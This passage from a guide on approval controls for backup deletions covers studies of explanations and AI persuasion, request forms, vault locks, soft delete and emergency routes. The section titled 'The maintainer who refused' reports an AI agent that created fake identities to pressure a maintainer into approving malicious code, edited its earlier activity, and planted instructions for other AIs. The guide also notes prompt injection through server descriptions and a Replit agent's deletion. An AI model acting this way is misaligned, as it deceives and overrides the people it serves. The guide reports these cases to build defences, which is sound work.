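The argument in favor made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. But each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. By the researchers' own figures, the share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47%, when people saw no explanation. This contradicts their conclusion that one-sided explanations increased that share, which they call "false trust".

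Other studies found that explanations helped or at least did no harm. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction recovered from 27.5% of its wrong predictions, while people who also saw its explanation recovered from 47.5%. The people who saw explanations also agreed more often with the AI's correct predictions.

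In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations did not make people rely too much on the AI. Participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% opened both every time. They often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. People who said they relied more on the AI tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less.

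The results probably conflict because only some participants could check what they read. An LSAT question contains the material needed to answer it, and the fact-checkers could open the evidence with one click. The students judging advanced physics had nothing to check against, and nobody can tell for certain from a table of facts whether a student passed. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this explanation is only a guess. Being able to check also doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors. In Skitka's flight simulator, people followed wrong instructions although accurate instruments were on the same screen.

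An approver who sees only the agent's reason is in much the same position as the students with the physics problems, while an approver who can open the vault, the inventory and the retention policy is closer to the fact-checkers.

### Persuasion in conversation

An approver with doubts may question the agent, which can answer immediately and at length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive such exchanges can be. Nearly 7,000 people had text conversations with an AI or a human persuader.

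In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a debater or an AI model. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Those who talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to professional fundraisers.

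The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuasion depended on how many factual claims a conversation contained, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with people's sense that the other party had made things up.

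These results don't show that an agent could talk an approver into deleting the wrong backups. An approver can leave the conversation and check the claims in a deletion request against the company's own systems, whereas nobody can look up the correct opinion on a policy. The most a donor could lose was £1, and the participants were survey volunteers with no professional duty to refuse.

The effect on opinions had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That fading does little to protect backups, because the agent needs the approver to agree only once.

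The findings suggest that approvers should not try to settle their doubts by debating with the agent. Each question brings another few hundred words of claims that the approver would also have to check. It is better to ask the person who gave the agent its task, or to look at the systems involved.

### The maintainer who refused

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed an incident in which a person refused an AI agent that pressed for approval. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse.

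In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organizations without authorization. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took the most serious actions. It tried to solve the challenge by inserting malicious code into an open-source project whose maintainers review changes before accepting them. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

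Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception emerged as the agent pursued its task, which makes this an example of an agent exceeding its authority. In some runs, a configuration error also led agents to treat the challenge as unsolvable by legitimate means, but AISI saw similar behavior in runs with correct instructions. It is still uncertain how far the agent recognized that it was dealing with real people.

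The case is evidence that a human approver can resist an agent's pressure. AISI reviewed all the runs, so it didn't find the case only because the maintainer refused. Still, it is a single case, and AISI warns that in several instances "the margin between failure and success was narrow". The maintainer could also read the code itself, an advantage many backup approvers lack. A person suspicious of the code could open it in an isolated environment, whatever the fake accounts said about it.

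Backup approvers should give no weight to messages supporting a request unless they come from accounts that the organization gave to known people, because one agent may have sent all of them. The approval system should also keep the original text of every request, so that an agent can't change its reason after someone objects.

### The agent may request but never approve

An organization can let an AI agent request a protected operation, but it should never let an agent approve a request, whoever made it. Permissions have to enforce this because written instructions may fail, as they did at Replit. After the deletion, Replit separated its development and production databases and restricted the agent to the development database by default.

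The agent's account should not belong to the backup approver group, and it should not be able to create accounts or change the group's members. It should also have no access to indirect routes to approval, such as a ticketing system that passes on decisions through a service account.

An approver's own AI assistant is an easily overlooked risk. If it can operate the approver's browser, it might open a pending request and press "approve" while clearing a list of tasks, and the log would show the approver's name. Approvers should use a browser or device that no agent can control to answer requests.

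After an agent's request is refused, only a person should be able to reopen it. Each new attempt gives the approver another chance to make a mistake, and an agent can rewrite its reason after every refusal with almost no effort, while a person might hesitate to ask ten times.

### A named person answers for the request

Every request from an agent should include the name of the person who set the agent's task. Before the request goes to the approver, that person should confirm that the task includes this deletion and that they have looked at the recovery points it would remove. For an agent that runs on a schedule, this person is the schedule's owner. If that person has left the company, the request should wait until someone else takes responsibility.

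The person who gave the agent its task counts as the requester, so a different person has to approve. If an administrator's agent has its own service account, backup software may let the administrator approve the agent's request, because the request and the approval come from different accounts. The organization needs a written rule against this, and whoever reviews the log should look for approvals by the person who set the task.

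People may confirm their agents' requests without reading them, as most testers did with the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. The rule is still useful because it gives the approver someone to call who knows what the agent was supposed to do. In the example of the failed nightly backup, a call would reveal that the administrator never asked for any deletions.

### A second AI reviewer is a filter

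An organization might use another AI system to review an agent's requests, and there is a reasonable case for letting that system replace the human approver. It can read every request in full at any hour and compare the target with the inventory. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who worked with a language model were more accurate than the model alone.

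One objection is that the reviewer may not recognize a dangerous request. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, but a request to remove "duplicates" looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the policy requires two copies. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent, or reads the same altered wiki page, may make the same mistake.

The requesting agent can also try to influence the reviewer. AISI's agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them, and some of its messages were meant to get people's AI coding tools to run malicious code. An AI reviewer that reads the agent's explanation is open to the same attack, and if it approves the wrong deletion, the organization has nobody to hold responsible.

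Used as a filter, the AI can stop a request or raise a concern, but its agreement never reduces the number of human approvals needed. Suppose it stops 89% of bad requests, the rate for Anthropic's check, and its errors are independent of the approver's:

| What the human approver does | Bad requests that get through both |
|---|---|
| Refuses 90% of the bad requests they see | 1.1% |
| Refuses 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers | 9.5% |
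| Accepts everything the AI has passed | 11% |

If the approver is careless, the AI filter accounts for most of the bad requests that are stopped. A careful approver stops nine-tenths of those the filter misses, but may become less careful on learning that the AI found nothing wrong. This seems to have happened to people who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them.

Approvers should record their decision before they see the AI's result. If the two disagree, the request should stay on hold until someone investigates. The AI can also review the request without the agent's explanation, using only the target, the current and proposed settings, the inventory and the retention policy. This makes the AI harder to manipulate, although an attacker could still hide instructions in a server's name or description.

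If an organization does show approvers the AI's reasoning, it should also show them the case against the deletion. In an exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias*, people who saw a model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong.

An AI reviewer is much easier to test than a person. In one afternoon it could complete the 59 trials needed to confirm a 5% error rate, which would take years with a human approver. The trials should include false claims about duplicates and instructions hidden in server descriptions, and the organization should repeat the trials whenever the supplier changes the model.

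## Writing a request that the approver can check

An approver can catch a false reason only by comparing it with facts the requester didn't supply. So the facts in a request should come from the backup system or another independent source, and the requester should write only the reason. This applies to requests from both people and AI agents.

According to Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, the company's cloud database can block a command that changes how long it keeps old versions of data. It then creates a request from the blocked command and prompts the administrator for a justification. Because the request is created from the command itself, the administrator can't misdescribe the command, though the justification may still be misleading.

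The approver can't judge a retention cut from the command alone, because "set retention to 7 days" doesn't show how many recovery points will be deleted.

### What the request should contain

| Field | Where the fact should come from |
|---|---|
| The exact operation, with old and new settings | Backup system |
| Every server and vault it affects | Backup system |
| Recovery points lost at the next clean-up, and later | Backup system |
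| Oldest date anyone could still restore | Backup system |
| Other copies, and when someone last restored from them | The system that holds the copies, and the restore log |
| Legal holds (orders to preserve data for a lawsuit or investigation) | The legal department's register |
| Whether anyone can undo the change, and until when | Vault settings and product documentation |
| The person who answers for the request | Staff directory |
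| The ticket | Ticketing system, opened directly |
| The reason | Requester |

A second copy counts only if the change leaves it alone. If the copy follows the same policy, it will shrink too.

A ticket number proves little unless somebody opens the ticket. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, recommend having software check the ticket. When support staff at Google look at a customer's payment details, they can link the access to a case number, and software can then confirm that the data belongs to the customer who opened the case. For a backup deletion, software could check that the ticket is open, names the same server and came from someone other than the requester.

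Few products fill in all these fields, so an organization may need a script that reads the vault through a view-only account and adds the results to the form. The requester must not be able to edit the script or its output. The script also depends on accurate records. Barrett and colleagues warn that low-quality data leads to incorrect security decisions. For example, an inventory that still lists the payroll server as a test machine would mislead even a careful approver.

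### A request to cut payroll retention

Suppose an approver receives this request on 5 October:

> Please reduce payroll backup retention from 90 days to 7 to free space. Ticket 4182. We can change it back if needed.

Each sentence could be sincere, but the approver can't tell what the change would destroy. A checkable version might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operation | Change daily retention in the policy "Daily-90" from 90 days to 7 |
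| Servers | Payroll, personnel records and timesheets |
| Lost at the next clean-up | 249 recovery points (83 for each server), dated 8 July to 28 September |
| Lost later | Each new point after 7 days instead of 90 |
| Oldest restore date in the vault | 29 September, instead of 8 July |
| Other copies | A second site, back to 22 September; last successful test restore on 2 September |
| Legal holds | Payroll data for July to September, because of a pay dispute |
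| Undo | Until soft delete ends, 14 days after the clean-up |
| Space freed | 830 GB, once soft delete ends |
| Who answers for it | The storage team's manager |
| Ticket | 4182, "Vault nearly full, find space" |
| Reason | "To free space" |

The poor version mentioned only payroll, but the policy covers two other servers as well. The requester may not have known.

The approver should look at the change before reading the reason, since the nurses in Sydney gained nothing measurable from checks in which the second nurse already had the answer. A sensible order is:

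1. Open the vault without using a link in the request, and compare the policy's settings and servers with the form.
2. Pick one server and compare the dates of its recovery points with the form, in case the script is wrong.
3. Read the organization's retention policy and the register of legal holds.
4. Confirm that the other copies exist and how far back they go.
5. Look for other pending requests that affect the same data.
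6. Open the ticket, then phone the person who answers for the request on a number from the staff directory.
7. Read the reason and compare it with the storage figures.
8. Approve or refuse, and record the fact that settled it.

The fifth check matters because two requests that are each harmless alone can together leave no backup. One might delete the copy in the vault and the other the copy at the second site, with each form listing the other copy as the one that will survive. According to Cohesity's *Troubleshooting issues with multi-person authorization*, NetBackup doesn't mark tickets to expire images as conflicting, so the approver has to spot the conflict without the software's help.

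In the example, the approver can refuse at the third check because of the legal hold. Any of these facts would also be enough:

- The change affects a server that the requester didn't mean to include.
- The retention policy requires the organization to keep the recovery points.
- No tested copy goes back as far as the policy requires.
- The ticket asks for something else, or the person named doesn't know about the request.
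- The approver can't establish one of the facts on the form.

Ticket 4182 asks someone to find space. It doesn't authorize anyone to delete payroll history.

The reason is true but weak. Suppose the vault holds one full copy of each server, 1,000 GB in all, plus 10 GB of changes for each of the other 89 nights. The cut removes 92% of the recovery points but frees only 830 GB, or 44% of the space, because the full copies stay. If the vault is filling by 50 GB a day, that space would last about 17 days. It also wouldn't become available for 14 days, because soft-deleted backups still take up space. Turning off soft delete to get the space sooner would make the deletion permanent.

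A better request would name one obsolete set of backups. Suppose a test server that the company retired in March has 1.6 TB of backups in the same vault. Deleting them would free almost twice as much space. The vault has 1 TB left, enough for 20 days, so even with the soft-delete delay, the space would be free six days before the vault filled up. The test server's owner would have to confirm that nobody needs the backups, and the deletion would need its own request. The freed space would last only 32 days, so the company should order more storage in the meantime. If the vault were going to fill up tonight, adding storage would be the only one of these options to work in time without losing a recovery point.

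### What current products show

Approvers often get much less information than this. In an example from NetApp's *Manage MAV protected operation requests in ONTAP*, an administrator asks to run "volume delete" with the object and comment fields blank, so an approver can't tell which volume would be deleted or why. However, a sample request in NetApp's *Manage multi-admin-verify approval requests* names both the volume and its storage machine. ONTAP can therefore show the target, and an organization should tell its approvers to veto any request that omits it.

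IBM's Spectrum Protect displays the full command. The "Reason" field in IBM's *QUERY PENDINGCMD (Display a list of commands that are pending approval)* is filled in by the person who approves, rejects or withdraws the command, so the requester has to give the approver a reason some other way. NetBackup shows changed settings more clearly, because its ticket details mark values as "UNCHANGED" or "UPDATED". That format would make it easier to spot a request that describes a retention cut as an increase.

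Amin91 (2024), in *deleting client require validation of one of the admins*, quotes a brief Commvault email requesting approval, which gives the user's name, "Delete Client" and the name of the client. An approver from the finance department might not know that a client in backup software is a protected machine. Commvault's *Using the Default Multi-Person Authorization Operations in the Command Center* explains that the operation retires and deletes the server.

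The documentation for these products describes the following details:

| Product | How the approver can identify the target | Requester's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Veeam | Operation and name, such as "Delete backup VM01" | Not among the logged details |
| NetBackup | Ticket details, with changed values marked | Comments on the ticket |
| Rubrik | The rule that the request triggered | Comments in the request's log |
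| NetApp | The command, and the object if the requester gave one | Optional comment |
| IBM | The full command | No field for it |
| Commvault | Operation and name of the machine | Not in the quoted email |
| AWS | Operation, account and region | Optional comment |
| Snowflake | The blocked command | Required |

None of these descriptions includes the oldest date from which anyone could still restore data. But Rubrik's documented queries return a field showing whether the next approval could be the last one needed, so an approver can at least see that they might be the last person to look at the request.

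An organization can add the missing facts outside the product. *Veeam v12.3 Some tips on safety features* (Andanet, 2025) describes a procedure in which the administrator sends a form to a reviewer and starts the deletion in Veeam. The reviewer verifies the documents and sends an opinion to a security officer from a different office, who approves or rejects the request. This procedure works with any product, but somebody must compare the form with the pending request, because Veeam doesn't connect the two.

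### Making approval cover only what the approver saw

An approval should cover only the operation the approver saw, and should lapse if anything important about that operation changes. Otherwise a requester could get approval for one deletion and carry out another, as is possible with a role grant in Azure.

Snowflake prevents the requester from switching commands after approval by running a command only if it exactly matches the approved request. The requester has three days after approval to submit it. North Pole Security, a security software company, also has the requester repeat the request, which uses up the approval so nobody can use it twice. IBM keeps the original command and runs it immediately after approval, according to its *SET COMMANDAPPROVAL (Specifies whether command approval is required)*.

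In NetApp's system, anyone with suitable permissions can run an approved operation unless the request lists the permitted users. Since version 9.13, a request can instead specify that the system runs the operation automatically on the final approval, so nobody chooses who runs it or when.

Barrett and colleagues recommend approving narrow operations instead of broad access where possible. They write that an approver who sees one small, well-defined action has "much more confidence in precisely what they are authorizing". Google Cloud's *Multi-party approval* describes a later tool for temporary access, which uses a digitally signed token containing the requester, the reviewers, the role, the resource and the start and end times. The signature protects those details against tampering, but the reviewer is still approving a role for a period, not a single deletion.

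The same command can have a different effect if it runs later. One of IBM's examples is "del file fake *", in which the asterisk stands for every matching name. If new data with a matching name arrives before the approval, the command will delete that too. The payroll request has the same problem, because someone could add a fourth server to "Daily-90" after the approver has counted three.

The approval should therefore apply to a fixed list of servers and settings. It can't require an identical list of recovery points, since a nightly backup adds a point and removes one every day. A practical rule is to let the approval lapse if:

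- someone changes the policy, its servers or the soft-delete setting
- the latest backup fails, or another copy becomes unavailable
- the legal department adds a hold
- the day ends before the operation runs

If the product can't enforce this, the approver can save the details and compare them with the log after the operation. That would reveal a substitution but not prevent it.

### Making it possible to refuse

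Good information helps only if the approver feels able to act on it. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, a senior engineer or "someone standing over their desk". They advise organizations to make sure, before building an approval system, that both the technology and the social dynamics allow someone to say no.

Two suggestions from Google's experience are to let approvers escalate a decision to a security team afterwards, and to have someone independent audit all or a sample of approvals. Neither comes with figures on how much it helps. Escalating afterwards may be too late for a backup deletion, so the approver also needs a way to pass the request to the security team before answering it. The form can also help, because "there is a legal hold on these dates" is easier to write to a senior colleague than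 "I don't trust this request". An approver who has no such fact but still feels pressured should be able to leave the request unanswered and ask someone outside the requester's chain of command to decide.

### Keeping the form short and the queue shorter

Approvers who receive many forms with a dozen entries each will probably start to skim them. If a full check takes ten minutes, a team that makes 200 changes a month would need about 33 hours of approvers' time to check them all. If only ten of those changes could cause the loss of a recovery point, checking just those would take less than two hours.

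Google advises classifying access by risk because not all data and actions need the same protection. It later did this when it added second-person approval to the administration console of Google Workspace, its office software. According to IT Brew's *Google offers multi-party approval option for vault-like admin actions* (2024), the feature is for actions with "a very high impact on an organization".

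Software can do some of this sorting. North Pole Security's software lets administrators write a condition that determines whether a request needs approval, and requires approval if it can't evaluate the condition. A backup team could use a similar condition to allow deletions without approval in a vault that contains only disposable test data. If the condition relied on a server's name or a "test" label, the requester might be able to avoid approval by changing the name or label. NetApp's exclusions by snapshot name have the same weakness.

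The form for the remaining requests should put the operation, the number of recovery points lost and the oldest remaining restore date at the top. Less urgent details, such as individual file names, can go on a second page. Large batches need to be split, because NetBackup lets one bulk request expire up to 100 images, and an approver can easily miss a payroll image in a list that long. Trial requests with a deliberate error, sometimes placed in the last field, can show whether approvers still read the whole form.

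## Adding delays, locks and an emergency route

A clear request makes a wrong approval less likely, but approvers will still give some. What happens next depends on the vault's other settings. Suppose an approver agrees to delete all 90 of the payroll server's recovery points because the request calls the server retired, although it is still running:

| Protection besides approval | What happens to the 90 points | How the company could still lose them |
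|---|---|---|
| None | They disappear immediately | It already has |
| Soft delete | They stay recoverable for 14 to 180 days in Azure | Nobody notices in time |
| Reversible immutability | The deletion fails | Someone turns immutability off first |
| Locked immutability | The deletion fails until each point reaches its date | Nobody notices before the dates pass |

Microsoft warns that without soft delete, neither the customer nor Microsoft can recover deleted backups.

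Reversible immutability adds less protection in Azure than it appears to in the table, because a requester who holds the role for an approved deletion can also use that role to turn immutability off.

### The two weeks after a wrong approval

If the vault has Azure's default 14-day soft delete, the wrongly approved payroll deletion could go like this:

| Day | What happens | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
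| 0 | Azure soft-deletes the backups and sends an alert | Whoever receives the alert |
| 1 | The nightly backup doesn't run, because protection has stopped | Someone who checks for missing servers as well as failed backups |
| 7 | A colleague rechecks the week's approved requests | The colleague, if they look up the server |
| 12 | The last safe day to raise the alarm, if investigating takes two days | |
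| 14 | Azure deletes the backups permanently | |
| 20 | The payroll department asks for an old file | Everyone, too late |

Holidays shorten the time further. If a deletion happens on Friday 18 December 2026, the 14 days end on New Year's Day, and a British company has only seven working days to notice it.

If someone raises the alarm on day 10, an administrator can undelete the backups, which restores the old recovery points. According to Microsoft, protection stays stopped after this, so the administrator must also resume backups for the server to get new recovery points. The ones it would have created on schedule during those ten days can't be replaced.

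The soft-delete window should be longer than the interval between reviews. If the window lasts w days, a review takes place every r days and the response takes t days, then the chance that a review comes in time is:

$$P(\text{in time}) = \min\left(1, \frac{w-t}{r}\right)$$

This assumes that the deletion could happen at any point between two reviews and that the reviewer always spots it. With two days to respond, the results are:

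| Soft-delete window | Weekly review | Monthly review | Quarterly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 100% | 40% | 13% |
| 35 days | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| 90 days | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Microsoft's advice on the length of the soft-delete window varies. Its best-practice guide recommends a window of more than 35 days, or one as long as the retention period. Microsoft's *Enable soft delete and immutable vaults* recommends at least 90 days for production vaults with critical data, and warns that a patient attacker can wait for the window to end. Azure charges nothing for 14 of the days and its normal storage rate for the rest, so with a 90-day window, each deletion incurs 76 days of storage charges.

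An administrator can also make soft delete "always-on", after which nobody can turn it off or shorten the window. Even then, it doesn't fully protect the snapshots Azure keeps for quick restores of virtual machines, because users can delete those directly before the window ends.

### Sending the alert to someone else

The approver is the wrong person to receive the only alert about a deletion. They approved deleting the payroll server's backups in the morning, so an alert that afternoon looks like confirmation that everything went to plan and gives them no reason to reconsider before day 14.

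The payroll department would react differently because it knows the server is still running. Suppose approvers wrongly accept 5% of bad requests, and the department notices nine out of ten of those mistakes when it gets the alert. Then only 0.5% of bad requests cause a permanent loss. If the alert goes only to the approver, that share probably stays close to 5%.

Azure can send its built-in alerts by voice call, text message or email. The security team should also receive them, along with alerts about changes to the settings. Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Backup* recommends an alert for when someone disables soft delete. For AWS, Elastic's *AWS Backup Vault Deleted or Vault Lock Removed* describes a ready-made rule in Elastic's security monitoring software. The rule searches the logs every five minutes for a deleted backup vault or a removed vault lock, and rates either as high severity.

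### Locks that someone can remove and locks that nobody can

AWS Backup can lock a vault in one of two modes. In governance mode, anyone with the right permission can remove the lock at any time. AWS's multi-party approval doesn't cover deletions, so one administrator with that permission could remove the lock and then delete the backups. In compliance mode, AWS allows changes during a "grace time" of at least three days. After that, neither AWS nor anyone using the customer's most powerful account can remove the lock while the vault contains backups.

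Azure has no grace time, but administrators can't lock a vault while creating it, according to Microsoft's *Manage Azure Backup Immutable vault operations*. They have to lock it afterward in the vault's settings.

By default, Azure keeps each recovery point immutable for as long as the backup policy retains it. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service in China also describes a fixed immutability period, which can be shorter than the retention period. With 90-day retention and 30-day immutability, no one could delete the payroll server's 30 newest recovery points, and deleting any of the other 60 would require approval. The documentation for the global service did not list this option in December 2025, so customers elsewhere may not have it.

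### Rubrik's lock with two named employees

With Rubrik's Retention Lock, a customer can change a locked policy only through Rubrik's support staff. While the lock is on, no administrator can shorten the policy's retention, remove a machine from it, send its archives elsewhere or delete it.

The process, as Rubrik describes it, has these steps:

1. The customer asks Rubrik to enable the feature and names at least two company officials who may approve changes.
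2. Rubrik vets the officials, who sign authorization letters.
3. When the customer later wants to weaken the policy, it contacts Rubrik Support.
4. Rubrik sends a change request to the officials through contacts agreed in advance.
5. After they have signed, Rubrik's staff make the change.

Rubrik's *Zero Trust Data Security™ Best Practices* (2023) specifies that both employees must authorize a change. Lengthening retention doesn't need their authorization.

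This arrangement combines a lock with approval. A thief who has every administrator's password still can't shorten retention, and a company that chose the wrong period can correct it. But the officials can be deceived like any other approvers, and a third party now has the power to make the change. If an official leaves, the company should name a replacement before it needs a signature. It should also ask Rubrik whether a third official can stand in for an absent one.

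According to Rubrik's guide, locked backups lose their immutability when they move to an archive, unless the archive has its own lock.

### Why locks might replace approval

A lock doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. It blocks deletion whether the request comes from a tired administrator, a dishonest one or an AI agent with a persuasive reason, and it works even when the team has only one member. It also makes it pointless to threaten an approver, as in the Brink's-Mat case, because no one can delete the backups.

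Microsoft states that approval "doesn't replace these data-protection mechanisms", meaning irreversible soft delete and locked immutability.

When a customer closes an AWS account, AWS keeps the account's backups for 90 days and then deletes them, even from a locked vault. Backup administrators should therefore not be able to close the account. In Azure, a customer must delete everything in a subscription before canceling it, so locked immutability prevents cancellation.

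An attacker might also make locked backups temporarily unusable without deleting them. In AWS, someone can disable the machine image that a server's backup depends on, which blocks restores until an administrator re-enables the image.

### Storage costs and mistaken settings

A lock protects mistaken settings as well as backups. The earlier vault, with 1,000 GB of full copies and 10 GB of changes a night, holds 1,890 GB with 90-day retention. If an administrator locks it with seven-year retention by mistake, it will grow to about 26,600 GB, 14 times as much.

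The company could limit the damage by starting again in a new vault, but it couldn't empty the old one. If it noticed the problem after a month, it would have to pay to store about 1,290 GB for almost seven years.

In AWS, the same mistake can stop backups altogether. The lock has a minimum retention period, and AWS rejects any new backup that would be kept for less time. If the backup plan keeps payroll data for 90 days and someone sets the lock's minimum to seven years, every new payroll backup will fail.

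The opposite mistake is to put a backup that never expires in a locked vault. In AWS re:Post's *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, a customer had accidentally done this with a vault locked in compliance mode and asked how to remove the backup. The only solution anyone offered was to close the AWS account, which would also delete all its other backups. Setting a maximum retention period makes AWS reject such backups, although it doesn't affect those already in the vault. AWS re:Post's *How to enforce Minimum and Maximum Retention Periods for AWS Backup Vault* explains how a company can impose these limits on the locks its staff create.

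Customers make this kind of mistake in Azure too. In *Need to have help removing immutability lock so that I can modify*, marcj (2026) described enabling immutability before correcting the retention policy. A Microsoft moderator replied that not even Azure Support could remove a lock. marcj later wrote "I had to contact Azure support", but the thread doesn't show whether the vault was locked or what support did.

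In a community article for Microsoft, Murray advises against locking a vault until the company is certain of the retention period. The company can first use reversible immutability for a month or two and check what the vault costs. In AWS, it can choose a longer grace time for the same purpose, but anyone with the right permission can remove the lock until that time ends.

### Demands to erase personal data

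UK and EU law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have organizations erase their personal data. An organization can't remove one person's record from a locked recovery point, but the UK regulator doesn't treat long locks as automatically unlawful for that reason.

According to the ICO's regulatory guidance, *Right to erasure*, a valid erasure request covers backups as well as live systems. The organization must respond within a month, or three months in complex cases. If it can't overwrite the backup immediately, it must put the data "beyond use", which means keeping it only until it is overwritten on the established schedule and using it for nothing else. It must also tell the person clearly what will happen to the backup copy.

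Suppose a former employee makes a valid erasure request on 3 September, and the company erases the live record on 20 September. With 90-day retention, the last backup containing the record dates from 19 September and expires on 18 December. The company should keep a short list of erased records, so that anyone who restores a backup before then can erase them again. The company can refuse to erase some payroll data, because the law requires employers to report salaries to the tax authority.

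A seven-year lock is harder to defend. The ICO considers data beyond use unlikely to pose a significant risk, but adds that this depends on the context. In 2012 guidance reported by IAPP (2012), a privacy professionals' association, the ICO also expected organizations to delete such data permanently once they had the means. An organization that chooses a seven-year lock prevents itself from deleting the data during that time.

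EU rules are less settled. The EDPB brings together the EU's data protection regulators. Its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), which drew on answers from 764 organizations, lists deletion from backups among seven recurring problems. The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what erasing data "without undue delay" means for backups.

Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, argues in *GDPR* (2017) that an organization needs each backup only for about as long as it takes to discover that the original is gone. That is a sensible basis for choosing the lock period, and one to three months fits it. Records that the law requires a company to keep for years belong in an archive that holds only those records.

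### What still needs approval under a lock

| Job | Why a lock doesn't take care of it |
|---|---|
| Creating a permanent lock | Nobody can correct the period afterwards |
| Removing reversible immutability or a governance-mode lock | One person could otherwise do it |
| Deleting points that have outlived the lock | Only the retention policy still keeps them |
| Stopping backups or running them less often | Locks protect old points and don't create new ones |
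| Shortening the soft-delete window | It remains possible unless soft delete is always-on |
| Changing encryption keys | The points survive but may become unreadable |
| Deleting snapshots kept outside the vault | Azure's immutability doesn't cover them |

If the product can't require approval for one of these jobs, the organization has to withhold permission to do it. A lock should reduce the number of requests approvers get, and a mistake does less damage because the newest recovery points survive it.

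### When deletion is urgent

Very few deletions are urgent, and most claimed emergencies have a better answer:

| Claimed emergency | What to do instead |
|---|---|
| The vault is nearly full | Add storage |
| The backups contain malware | Mark those points as unsafe and keep them as evidence |
| The backups contain a leaked password | Change the password |
| Someone has demanded erasure | Erase the live record and put the backup beyond use |

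The emergency route may be needed when a court orders certain data destroyed by a fixed date, or when a contract requires the organization to destroy another company's confidential files within hours. A case qualifies if serious harm will occur before the normal approvers can answer and nothing short of deletion would prevent it.

An emergency deletion should need as many approvals as any other, but different people should give them, and more quickly. Two senior people from outside the backup team could authorize it, such as the heads of legal affairs and security, each with a named deputy. If a court has ordered the deletion, the head of legal affairs can phone the court to confirm that the order is real.

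Before writing the procedure, the organization should find out whether anyone can carry it out:

| Protection | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Azure, locked immutability | Nobody, according to Microsoft's moderator |
| AWS, compliance mode after the grace time | Nobody, short of closing the account |
| AWS, governance mode | Any user with the right permission |
| Rubrik Retention Lock | Rubrik Support, after the named officials sign |

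NetApp's support staff can also turn off its approval rule. There is no emergency route in the first two cases, and the legal department should know that before it promises a court that the company will delete anything.

Where a route does exist, it could work like this:

1. The requester fills in the normal form and adds the deadline and the harm that would follow from missing it.
2. The system immediately notifies the normal approvers, the security team and the data's owner. Backup administrators must not be able to suppress or edit this message.
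3. The two emergency approvers check the facts and telephone each other before they answer.
4. They allow one deletion, or in Azure grant the role for one hour on a Guard that covers only the affected vault.
5. Soft delete stays on. If the order demands permanent destruction sooner than the window allows, the lawyers have to ask for more time.
6. The permission expires without anyone having to remember it.
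7. Someone who took no part reviews the deletion within two working days, while the company can still reverse it.

Nobody should disable the approval rule to make an urgent deletion. In Azure, the reviewer must check that the vault still has its Resource Guard, its immutability setting and its full soft-delete window.

The route also depends on storing the emergency approvers' credentials where no one person can get at them. A yearly practice run on a disposable backup is worthwhile, since people who have never used the procedure are likely to look for a way around it.

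### Restoring should rarely wait for the same people

As with AWS's recovery access, slow approval does far more harm to a restore than to a deletion. An attack that makes a restore necessary may also have locked the approvers out of their accounts. In the earlier example of two approvals from three people, each reachable 80% of the time, about one restore in ten would stall at the start because too few approvers could be reached.

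Restoring a backup leaves it intact, so the risk of losing recovery points doesn't justify waiting for approval. The risks of restoring are that someone will read sensitive data or overwrite newer data on a working server. On-call administrators can avoid overwriting data by restoring to a new machine in an isolated part of the network. They could do this without approval, with an alert to the security team.

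Approval makes more sense when a restore would send sensitive data to a different account or outside the company. Those requests should go to a separate group that is reachable at any hour and whose logins don't depend on production systems, as in AWS's arrangement for recovery access.

### Choosing a combination

These are starting points based on the reasoning above, and no study has compared them:

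| Data | Team and automation | Lock | Soft delete | Approval for deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable test data | Any team, with scripts that delete nightly | None | 14 days | None, in a separate vault |
| Ordinary business data | One administrator | 30 days | 35 days or more | An outside approver, if a suitable one exists |
| Ordinary business data | Several administrators, few scripts | Reversible | 35 days or more | One person other than the requester |
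| Data the company can't operate without | One or two administrators | Full retention period | 90 days or more | An outside approver for whatever the lock leaves open |
| Data the company can't operate without | Larger team | 30 to 90 days | 90 days or more | Two of three |
| Data the company can't operate without | Scripts or AI agents with access to the systems | Full retention period | 90 days or more, always-on | Two of three people, and no deletion rights for software |

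If the vault holds a lot of personal data, a full-length lock is easier to justify when the retention period is itself short.

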